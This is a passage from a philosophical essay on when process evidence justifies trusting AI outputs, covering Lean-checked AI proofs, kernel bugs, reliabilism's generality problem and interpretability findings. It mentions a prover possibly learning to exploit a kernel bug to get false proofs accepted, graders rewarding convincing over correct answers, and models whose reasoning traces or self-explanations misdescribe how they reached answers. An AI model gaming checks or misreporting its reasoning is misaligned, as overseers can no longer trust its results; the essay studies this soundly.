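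The comparisons are easier to see in the training of AI models. Developers adjust a model until its outputs match labels, or until human or automatic graders approve of them. Explaining a model's reliability by its training therefore supports trusting it on whatever the labels record. Probes that researchers train on labelled answers depend on those answers in the same way. Durán retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was statistically accurate because such patients did well in the hospital records, apparently because doctors gave them more intensive care. Training had made the model good at predicting what happens to patients who get the usual treatment, but the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without it. The records contained hardly any checked answers to that question.

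Where graders can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training rewards answers that look right to them. The explanation then gives reason to expect convincing answers, but a user who can't check the source most needs correct ones.

### A proof that the process is sound

Duede calls an instrument theoretically mediated if it works by carrying out a procedure people designed from known principles. A computer simulation of a double pendulum is an example. Nobody can solve the pendulum's equations exactly, but mathematicians can prove that, under stated conditions, stepping through them numerically gives a close approximation. The proof shows that the output is nearly right if the equations are. But physicists learnt that the equations describe pendulums from pendulums and other moving bodies, so trusting the simulation still depends on checked answers about the physical world.

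A proof of soundness can establish much more in pure mathematics, where there is no physical system, such as a pendulum, to describe incorrectly. The clearest case is a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, then a theorem proved this way is true, however long its proof.

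On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two numbers computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, both formulas have more than six billion terms. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant, but the theorem implies that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

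Anthropic's model may have found the argument through deep insight or an enormous amount of trial and error. Someone who trusts the theorem because Lean accepted the proof can mostly ignore the difference. By contrast, the reason to take Ramanujan's unproved results seriously was his record.

Lean has checked the model's answer, but Lean's own verdict also needs support, and nobody compares that verdict with a known truth. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026. The proof takes up roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for any human to digest. People accept Lean's verdict because of what they know about how the checker works. This is strong process evidence, but almost all of it is about the checker rather than the model.

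### What a passed check leaves to trust

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines collections of problems for testing AI provers, lists ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one, such as a missing hypothesis or the wrong kind of number. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that a mathematician would read as a claim about ordinary subtraction may therefore be a different claim or a vacuous one.

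Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recommends that people concentrate on this and leave the line-by-line checking to the kernel. This can greatly reduce how much people have to read. For Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about breaking functions up into waves, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts the statements and the definitions they need at 170 lines on top of Lean's mathematics library, less than a hundredth of the whole project.

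Some theorems have statements that are harder to read than others. Anyone who knows what a power is can follow the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, although an AI-written Lean proof of it runs to 13 million lines. Stating VP ≠ VNP requires defining arithmetic circuits, families of polynomials and the two classes. One way to test such definitions is to try them on familiar cases, for instance by checking whether they put the determinant in VP, the easy class, where mathematicians know it belongs. These familiar cases are checked answers from the same field as the theorem.

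The paper accompanying a formal proof may also claim more than the proof establishes. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), citing the project's documentation, reports that one of the theorems depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised. It also reports that a human reader has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture as Aaronson and Ambainis published it.

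The kernel is software and has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found one that let a specially written program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records the fix. The usual protection is to run a second checker that someone else wrote. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers.

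That is right, but two checkers can both accept the same false proof. Nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey, did not have the July bug. Yet the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, this happened because each had a bug of its own. Lean's developers later fixed another bug, and The Lean Language Reference notes that this time nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof.

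Suppose each of three checkers has a 1% chance of accepting some false proof. If their errors are independent, all three will accept it one time in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance that all three share a flaw that makes them accept it, perhaps because their developers misread the same part of Lean's logic, the chance that all three accept it rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth checker with the same flaw would hardly reduce that chance, so Goldman's point about experts who copy one another applies to programs too.

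These bugs also make it somewhat relevant how the model found its proof. An honest mistake would be unlikely to trigger the July bug, which could be reached only by sending a declaration straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught it. A system whose training rewards whatever Lean accepts might learn to do that. *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It recommends a tool called comparator, which confirms that the theorem matches the one in a trusted file, builds the proof in isolation and can run several kernels on it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked for cheating in the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about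 a hundred of the 13 million lines.

### Can a source vouch for itself?

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presents another checker for Lean, written in Lean, and uses Lean to prove parts of the kernel correct. If the kernel accepted false proofs, it might have accepted this one. The exercise is still useful because someone who tries to prove a faulty kernel correct will usually get stuck at the fault, so success is more likely if the kernel is sound. Many other attempts to use a source to show its own reliability are no more likely to succeed if the source is reliable. The best-known examples come from a debate about reliabilism.

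According to Goldman's 1979 version of process reliabilism, perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because they mostly produce true ones, which wishful thinking and guesswork do not. A process that starts from other beliefs only has to produce mostly true beliefs when the beliefs it starts from are true. The believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her, although she has never checked whether her eyes are reliable.

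On this theory, the second premise of the inference has to be true, but nobody has to have established it. The theory is attractive as an account of the child, but it doesn't help someone who is wondering whether a particular source is reliable, and using it for that purpose gives strange results.

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes Roxanne, whose car has a reliable petrol gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and comes to believe that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight, the gauge, and her deductive and inductive reasoning are all reliable, so a simple reliabilism seems to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, even though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers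 call this bootstrapping. Her method would produce the same perfect record if the gauge were stuck on "full", so in Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. On such a theory, someone could test her colour vision by comparing how things look with what she knows of their colours, even though she learned those colours by looking. Anyone who rejects all such theories must hold that people need to know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. It is then hard to see how anyone could start learning from eyesight, for example, because they would need to use it to find out whether it is reliable.

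William Alston called an argument that a source is reliable epistemically circular if one has to rely on that source to accept the premises. The argument that eyesight is reliable because natural selection shaped it is circular in this way, since biologists used their eyes to establish that explanation. Alston allowed that such an argument can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable. But a crystal-ball gazer could use the ball to confirm the ball's own predictions, and the argument would look the same to the person making it, so it can't help someone who has to choose between eyes and crystal balls.

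A language model that grades its own answers is in the same position as Roxanne's gauge. A score of 98% shows mainly that its grades are consistent with its answers. Disagreement would be more informative. If someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question many times and it answers "yes" 70% of the time, at most 70% of its answers are true. Inconsistent outputs can therefore put a ceiling on a source's reliability, but a perfectly consistent source could still be wrong every time.

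### Must anyone look inside the algorithm?

Durán draws on reliabilism to argue that scientists can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output without examining its inner workings. On the rival view, which Durán calls transparency, a person is justified if someone has shown the path through the algorithm that led to the output and she has reason to think that this was the path. On Durán's view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified if the algorithm is reliable. People assess its reliability using "reliability indicators", which include technical performance, the use of accepted scientific knowledge in building the algorithm, and the scrutiny of its results by other scientists. No single indicator guarantees reliability.

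Durán's main illustration is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was about 95% accurate on a set of about 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with the "criminal" and "non-criminal" labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that this gives no one a reason to believe that a given person is a criminal, because the network has no connection with what is known about crime. Durán also thinks transparency would not help, because it would be circular to justify an output by the same functions that produced it.

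The charge of circularity goes too far. Roxanne's mistake was to test the gauge by its own readings. If she had opened it and followed a wire to a float in the tank, she would have learnt something new. Durán's example still shows that the path from photograph to verdict supports only the first premise of the inference. Sometimes, though, knowing the path is enough to show that the process is bad. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suspected that Wu and Zhang's network had largely learnt to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. If an inspection had confirmed this, the problem would have been clear without a theory of crime. Durán concedes in a note that some methods of explaining a model's behaviour might reveal that it ignores the scientifically relevant features of a picture.

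Computational reliabilism also depends more on checked answers, and on the inside of the algorithm, than its contrast with transparency suggests. One of Durán's technical indicators is validation, such as comparing an algorithm's projection of the course of a disease with clinical data from earlier patients of the same type. That comparison is outcome evidence in the same domain. Another indicator is whether the algorithm incorporates accepted knowledge, as BenevolentAI does in its graph of drugs, genes and diseases. Somebody applying this indicator has to look at what the algorithm contains or take the developers' word for it. Baricitinib's standing became clear only after further laboratory tests and a public dispute about its dangers for patients with weak immune systems.

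Durán admits to not fully knowing how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. This matters most where validation is impossible. A scientist may then know that an algorithm had competent authors and that its design respects current theory, but have no way to turn this into a degree of confidence.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes a different objection to the demand for transparency. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve better in other ways. For example, a bank can check for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions across groups of applicants, without knowing how the model works. This argument is persuasive when people can check outcomes. Without such checks,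 they have fewer alternatives to examining how the model works, though that doesn't show that examining it will succeed.

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning and asks what justifies them. The justification for trusting a simulation doesn't extend to deep learning, because people know the arithmetic a trained network performs but not what principles, if any, it implements, or when those principles apply. The justification for trusting experts doesn't extend to it either. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because of the mathematician's standing and because other mathematicians reviewed the proof. But as the philosopher John Hardwig put it, the chain of appeals to authority "must end somewhere", with a person who has the evidence. Duede says that even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. Duede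 concludes that the reliability of deep learning is a new category for philosophy, and regards studying networks by observation and experiment as a promising but immature way of justifying trust in them.

AI-written Lean proofs, which became prominent only after Duede wrote, are an exception to this. A network can now put its reasons into a form that a reliable program can check, even when no person could, and in these cases Duede's chain ends with that program. The exception covers only questions that have formal proofs.

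Kathleen Creel and John Zerilli, whose arguments Duede reports with approval, hold that opacity keeps scientists from learning the facts they would need to justify relying on a model. Creel distinguishes knowing the general rules a program follows, knowing how its code implements them, and knowing what happened on a particular run. With a neural network, scientists know what happened on a run but not the general rules the network follows. Cynthia Rudin responds that when the stakes are high, people should build models whose rules they can read instead of using opaque ones.

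The pneumonia model is a good test of this dispute because both sides can cite it. Durán uses it to show that accuracy and expert design are not enough without scrutiny by the physicians who will rely on the outputs. Caruana and colleagues drew a lesson closer to Rudin's. The strange rule about asthma had been found in a model simple enough to read, and the worry was that a more accurate neural network might have learnt the same rule, and others like it, where nobody could see them. I think this is the better lesson for cases in which nobody can check answers, since physicians can't object to a rule they don't know about. But physicians still needed medical experience to judge the process they found by reading the model. They recognised the rule as dangerous because they already knew what untreated asthma does to people.

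### Independent of which checked answers?

Whether process evidence is independent of checked answers depends on which answers are meant. Almost any evidence worth having is independent of a checked answer to *the question at hand*, since anyone who had that answer would not need the evidence. Even a track record is independent in this sense, as in Goldman's example of the eclipse of 2130.

Independence from checked answers *in this domain* is much rarer, and strong process evidence requires it. Galileo's telescope had this independence in 1610 for the moons of Jupiter, if it was reasonable then to assume that the telescope worked the same way on the sky as on Earth. Similarity to an accepted method can also provide it, again with an assumption about what carries over. An explanation by training or evolution seldom does, because it supports trust only on the kinds of question for which selection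 rewarded correct answers. The Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP comes very close, because trust in it does not rest on a record of correct answers about which computations are hard, apart from the familiar cases that help readers confirm the definitions.

For any source that people actually use, evidence about its process probably depends on checked answers somewhere. People trust Lean partly because engineers have tested the computers it runs on, it has handled many known theorems correctly, and its bugs have been found and repaired. Some philosophers would exempt the simplest logical rules, which they think people can see are valid just by understanding them. That exemption might cover a proof of three lines, but not one of 17 million. Alston's argument also implies that nobody could show that reason is reliable without reasoning.

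Where a domain ends is also partly a matter of choice. If the domain is all of mathematics, Lean has a long record in it, and trusting its check of a proof that VP ≠ VNP means extending ordinary outcome evidence about the checker to one more theorem. If the domain is only theorems about the limits of arithmetic circuits, nearly all of Lean's record falls outside it.

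## Which description of a process fixes how reliable it is?

A woman looks out of her window at dusk and believes that her brother is coming up the path. We can correctly describe the process that produced her belief as seeing, seeing at dusk, or seeing a familiar face at dusk. Suppose people are right 95% of the time about what they see, 80% of the time about what they see at dusk, and 97% of the time about familiar faces at dusk. It is then unclear which rate applies to her process. The inference from process to answer depends on settling this, because its second premise, "P is reliable on questions of this kind", assumes that the source used one process P with one success rate.

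### The generality problem

Goldman recognised the difficulty when he introduced process reliabilism in 1979, and philosophers now call it the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, press it with the example of Smith, who knows her trees and sees through a window, on a sunny afternoon, that there is a maple near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a type of process can have one, and the sequence belongs to endlessly many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, and she judged a tree's species from the shape of its leaves. She also classified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the windowpane, which is a type of task people are generally bad at.

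Without a rule for choosing the type of process, a theorist can first decide whether a belief is a good one and then describe the process to match. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then working out which features are suitable once the winners are known. They want a rule that is general, leads to plausible verdicts and doesn't already contain an evaluation. Sorting all beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence would fail the last requirement. Beliefs based on adequate evidence are no doubt mostly true, but deciding whether a belief is one of them is the evaluation the theory was supposed to provide.

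Everyday categories are too broad to provide a rule for choosing the description that fixes a process's reliability. A quick glance, for example, reliably shows that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are more exact, but one event can fall under several of them. When a pot of water boils at sea level, it is an example of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and physics includes true generalizations about each.

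Another idea is to use the narrowest type, which includes everything about the case that helped cause the belief. Suppose Smith and Jones each look at a leaf with a pattern of notches that only elms have, and both conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Anyone who goes from exactly those notches to the belief "elm" will be right, so under this rule Jones's process is as reliable as Smith's. The type is so narrow that the absurdity of Jones's method makes no difference.

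The conversation may sometimes settle which type of process a speaker means. If the owner of an old car lists three ways of starting it and then calls the one he used reliable, we know what he means. But most remarks about what people know come without a list, and a speaker can have the wrong process in mind. Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a glimpse in poor light, when she recognised its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". According to the topic summary on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, it is still undecided whether the solutions philosophers have offered succeed.

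Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that the problem affects anyone who trusts a belief because a reliable method produced it, whether or not they are reliabilists. In one example, a doctor uses a simple decision tree to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. The tree is based on his blood pressure, his age and whether his heart is beating too fast, and she knows that it is more accurate than doctors' own judgment. It classifies him as low risk, and she is justified in believing this.

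Paula balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these optimistic beliefs by pointing out that they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she formed between noon and five. If she got 2,970 of 3,000 sums right and all ten of her predictions are false, almost 99% of the beliefs of this type are true. Her argument has the same form as Sandra's.

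If every theory of justification faces the generality problem, the problem is not a special reason to reject reliabilism. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends replies that deflect the demand for a theory of relevant types instead of trying to meet it. Such replies may be enough to save a theory of justification, but someone deciding how far to trust a source still has to choose which success rate to use.

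### Algorithm and parameters

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons draws on cognitive psychology to propose that two acts of belief formation belong to the same type if and only if they use the same algorithm, down to the steps that the brain carries out directly, with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to an output. Looking up a product in a memorised table, adding repeatedly, and using the column method learnt at school are different algorithms for multiplying, even when they give the same answers. A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as how a person distributes her attention or the contrast in the image on her retina.

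The woman at the window was then doing something like recognising a face by sight, with a certain contrast, image size, level of attention and sharpness of memory. Dusk matters because it lowers the contrast, and familiarity because it sharpens her memory of the face. The day of the week does not matter, since it is not a variable in any psychological law.

Lyons also needs to stop the types from becoming so narrow that recognising a dog and recognising a cat count as different processes merely because the animals differ. The test is whether damage could in principle remove one ability and leave the other. If it could not, both abilities use the same algorithm.

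Lyons accepts some odd consequences of the proposal. Suppose someone judges an argument valid whenever they can't think of a counterexample in a few tenths of a second. Logical form plays no part in this procedure, so they may occasionally accept an invalid argument like "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". Lyons holds that the resulting belief is exactly as justified as one the same person reaches from a valid argument with the same parameter values. Similarly, if a birdwatcher identifies all birds by one algorithm but is much more accurate with some species, and no parameter distinguishes those species from the others, all her identifications are equally justified. Some other reliabilists disagree.

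Lyons defends this verdict with the case of someone who "multiplies" by adding. For positive whole numbers, this method gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. Lyons says that the person's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is no more justified than the rest of her products. James Beebe proposed a different rule, which divides a type further as long as the division changes the share of true beliefs. Adding gives the right product in one case out of a hundred for whole numbers from 1 to 10, in one case out of four for the numbers 1 and 2, and always for 2 × 2, so nothing in the rule stops the division before it reaches that single case. Lyons reports that Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson showed that on Beebe's rule a belief is justified if and only if it is true.

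Lyons's verdict on 2 × 2 seems right as a judgment of the person who adds. But someone who knows that she adds should trust her on 2 × 2 and on no other product of positive whole numbers. They want to know how likely her answer is to be true, given what they know, and they can judge that without finding the one correct type of process. They should use the narrowest description they can apply without already knowing the answer, provided they have some evidence of the success rate under it. If they know that a birdwatcher is poor at identifying sparrows, his success rate for sparrows is a better guide to the next sparrow than his rate for all birds.

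This also works for Paula, who knows which beliefs she formed after 4:55 and has good reason to expect them to be less accurate than her sums. It helps less with a language model, because a user often can't tell which of its answers are the less reliable ones. Narrower descriptions are also more relevant but tend to cover fewer checked answers, which leaves less evidence for judging reliability.

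### What a language model does when it answers

A language model produces every answer, correct or not, by predicting the next word, so the success rate under this description is an average over everything people ask the model. Queloz and Beckmann similarly object that a full mathematical account of the model's layers would apply equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. Calling the process pattern-matching doesn't help much either, because the term covers both a model that matches patterns in how diseases cause symptoms and one that matches patterns in medical wording, and the first deserves more trust.

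Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to say which kinds of pattern-matching deserve trust will end up reintroducing the concept of understanding under another name. A sceptic about machine understanding could reply that this is a dispute about a word. Either way, a useful description has to distinguish mechanisms that tend to give right answers from those that don't.

Some narrower descriptions are now available. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues found a circuit of just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns the question into 8 + 6, gets 14, and converts this into February. Feucht and colleagues had expected it to use a separate representation for months, with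 twelve positions arranged in a circle. By Lyons's standard, doing a sum and counting months on a calendar share at least their central step, although in everyday terms they are different activities. Describing the process as "it applied its addition circuit" supports much more trust in the next sum or date than describing it as "it predicted the next word", as long as the model goes on using the circuit.

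A single answer usually has more than one mechanism behind it, a condition Queloz and Beckmann call polyphony. Each layer of a model reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results to it, so later layers work from the total. Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury with a new panel every morning, which reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury reaches one verdict at the end, without anyone presiding.

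Suppose one mechanism in a model adds 2 to the score for the answer "valid" and another subtracts 3. The model will lean towards "invalid", and nobody could tell from its answer that one mechanism had raised the score for "valid".

### Sound circuitry and its conditions

Queloz and Beckmann call the kind of mechanism that deserves trust "sound circuitry". It is a combination of features, connections between them, and circuits whose states correspond, at least roughly and not by accident, to the things in the domain that matter for the task and to how those things depend on one another. The model's steps must also use this correspondence, so that the circuitry would give correct answers across a specified range of cases if the model applied it and let it determine the output. Soundness comes in degrees. On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if sound circuitry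 meets the four conditions mentioned earlier: it is present in the model, recruited (activated by the case), recruited correctly (applied to the right facts about the case) and in control of the output.

The conditions must hold across a scope, meaning a stated range of cases and circumstances of use. These circumstances include how much the model may write before it answers, because a model that must answer immediately has little opportunity to coordinate its mechanisms.

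"It guesses from sums it remembers" is a true description of part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but that part can be right far less often than the whole process. The model combines an estimate of about 92, which comes from stored associations between sums and their answers, with a final digit of 5. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. If the model in effect picks the nearest number with the right last digit, it will get the right total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Suppose, using invented rates, that the estimate is exactly right only 10% of the time but within that margin 98% of the time. If the last digit is right 99% of the time and the two kinds of error are independent, the model would give the right total about 97% of the time.

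When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and add the tens. That method is sound and the answer is correct, but the model didn't use that method. Someone who judged the model's arithmetic by this explanation would be judging the wrong process.

People who can explain a task can usually do it. Mancoridis and colleagues found a clear case in which a model could explain a task but failed to do it. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then used "soft" to rhyme with "out" when completing a poem, and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that evidence about one ability should not automatically count as evidence about another.

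The film-review classifier that relied on actors' names performed well without a sound basis. Components that carry information from one word to another shifted the verdict according to the name before the model had fully processed the review. On reviews like those in its training data, "it judges how favourable the review is" and "it goes by the actor" predicted much the same answers. When the researchers swapped the names, the success rates under these two descriptions diverged. The model may still have had a sound way of judging reviews that the names outweighed.

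In the other two cases, researchers found a sound mechanism behind wrong answers. The Manhattan taxi model predicted each turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. It used a faithful map but located the taxi badly on it. Sometimes its predictions implied physically impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that faced east. On detours, and on trips twice as long as those in training, the model represented the taxi's position too weakly. As noise built up across the map, a wrong intersection could become active and produce an illegal turn.

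The syllogism case is a failure of control. Kim et al. and Valentino et al. identified a circuit that correctly classifies arguments as valid or invalid by their form, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content interfere with it. For example, the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid (given that there are apples), but the model is less likely to accept it than a valid argument with sensible premises about apples and fruit.

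Rai and colleagues give stronger evidence that a good mechanism can be outweighed in this way. In models that made mistakes balancing brackets, they found that amplifying the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. That would be very unlikely unless those mechanisms already carried the right answer.

Lyons's scheme fits these cases quite well. The brain estimates depth by combining several visual cues, and Lyons counts the weight it gives each cue as a parameter. By analogy, the weight a model gives to form relative to content and how strongly the taxi model records its position would also be parameters. A test on short, ordinary routes and a test on detours would then measure different types of process, although the model uses the same map in both.

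Queloz and Beckmann draw a related distinction between the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, and how much that understanding controls what the model does. A model can have a patchy record because its mechanism is dependable but shallow, or because it often fails to use an excellent mechanism. Better circuitry would improve the record in the first case, while the second calls for more consistent use of the existing circuitry.

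### Two mistaken inferences

A model may contain several sound mechanisms that are each sufficient to answer the same kind of question. So if researchers find one sound circuit for a kind of question, and then find questions of that kind on which the circuit is inactive, they can't conclude that no sound mechanism produced those answers. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the localisation fallacy. It assumes that any sound mechanism at work must be the one the researchers had found. GPT-2 Small, for instance, can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers suppress one of the components that copy the name, others in later layers make up for it.

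Learning that a known circuit was idle can still be a good reason to trust an answer less. Suppose that on certain questions the known circuit produces 80% of the answers, another sound circuit produces 10% and a shortcut produces 10%. As in the earlier example, sound circuits are right 95% of the time and the shortcut 55% of the time. Confidence in an answer then starts at 91%. If an inspector learns that the known circuit was idle, the other sound circuit and the shortcut are equally likely to have produced the answer, so her confidence should fall to 75%. Committing the fallacy would lower it too far, to 55%, while ignoring the finding would wrongly leave it at 91%.

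The heuristic exclusion fallacy is inferring that a process is unsound because part of it is a crude rule of thumb. This inference is often fair with people. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problems. But in a model, other pathways may correct for the crude one. When a model adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates the sum and another corrects the estimate by working out the last digit.

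But crude rules are often as unreliable as they look, and the film-review classifier used one too. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector has to find out what happens to the answer when the rule goes wrong. In the addition example, an estimate of 93 or 97 instead of 92 would still lead to 95. In the classifier, a misleading name often reversed the verdict, so the rest of the model was often too weak to correct the error.

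### Does interpretability solve the problem?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that finer descriptions of the process cannot explain when people may rely on AI systems. On Lyons's scheme, a user who believes every output of an image-recognition system goes through the same process every time, because nothing in her thinking changes with the image. Yet Alcorn and colleagues tested a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but got 97% of their possible poses wrong. It mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Nearly every such system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, but it seems wrong to say that nobody can form a justified belief by using one.

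Buijsman proposes keeping the type broad but counting successes only over inputs similar to the actual one and answers with similar content. One study of systems that classify faces by gender found about 99% accuracy for white men and only 65% for the group with the worst results. If the input is a white man's face, Buijsman would count mainly similar faces, so the system would be reliable in this case. The success must also not be accidental, and this condition is met because the system learnt mostly from faces like his.

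Part of the argument depends on the claim that an AI system follows exactly the same steps for every input. This is true of its basic operations, because a model does the same kinds of multiplication and addition whatever it reads, but it is often false of its circuits. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3 does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each active only for certain ranges of numbers. Such differences in process could separate good answers from bad ones, even if the user knows nothing about them. Because they are differences in what causes the answer, it is also harder to object that someone chose them afterwards to fit the verdict. In this respect, interpretability offers the kind of principled description that Conee and Feldman asked for.

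It doesn't settle the range, though. Buijsman admits that the range must be neither too wide nor too narrow, but gives no rule for its size. Similarity is also hard to measure, since changing a single pixel can make an image-recognition system give a completely different answer. Queloz and Beckmann's definition has the same gap, because it calls circuitry sound only relative to a "specified scope", which someone still has to choose. The definition also risks being circular. If "recruited correctly" just meant that the answer came out right, we would have to know whether the answer was right before we could tell whether the condition was met.

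In the taxi case, the researchers could compare the position the model had recorded with the taxi's actual intersection, so they could tell what had gone wrong whether or not the next turn was legal. In the addition case, the mechanism shows the limits of the scope, because the method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5 and the last digit is right. Anyone who understands why a procedure works can often say where it will stop working, and then the choice of scope is no longer arbitrary.

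Judging how reliable a process is from its description is much harder when the answer depends on facts about the world that the inspector doesn't know. Suppose she establishes that a model gave its diagnosis because it connected the patient's symptoms to a disease. This describes the process much better than "it predicted the next word", but she would need medical knowledge to say in which patients those symptoms indicate that disease.

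## Do written reasoning traces show how a model reached its answer?

The most accessible description of a language model's process is the one the model writes itself. Suppose a model produces two pages of reasoning to support its answer that a footbridge design is safe. An engineer can check the loads, formulas and arithmetic. If they are correct, she has good reason to believe that the design is safe, whether the model reached its answer this way or put the argument together afterwards. A town councillor who can't follow the formulas may be impressed by the same two pages, but only because they look like expert work.

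Goldman calls the engineer's justification direct and the councillor's indirect. A listener has direct argumentative justification when they have good reason to accept an argument's premises and to think that the premises strongly support its conclusion. A listener with indirect argumentative justification infers how much a speaker knows from how well the speaker argues, and then infers from that knowledge how likely the speaker is to be right. The first step is an inference to the best explanation, because expertise is supposed to explain why the speaker argues well.

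Only the councillor treats the trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer, so its faithfulness matters to her but not to the engineer. If the model reached the answer some other way and wrote the argument afterwards, the trace still shows that the model has some knowledge of bridges, but not that it used this knowledge to reach the answer. Most readers do some of both, checking the steps they can and trusting the rest.

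In a footnote, Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where a convincing one earns a lot of money, as it did in the time of the sophists (paid teachers of argument in ancient Greece) and still does in adversarial courts. For a reader who can't check a reasoning trace, its orderly, confident steps are like an expert's demeanour, and the developer's training may reward them.

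### Faithful, valid and legible

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose judging traces by their faithfulness and their validity. A trace is valid, in the sense that matters here, if its steps really do support its answer. It is legible if a person can follow it. Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is a prime number. (It isn't, because 13 × 17 = 221.) Each property can fail while the other two hold:

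- The trace finds the factors 13 and 17, but the model took its answer from a note in the prompt and would have given it whatever the trace contained. This trace is valid and legible but not faithful.
- The trace reasons that numbers ending in 1 are always prime, so 221 is prime, and the model really did use this rule. This trace is faithful and legible but not valid.
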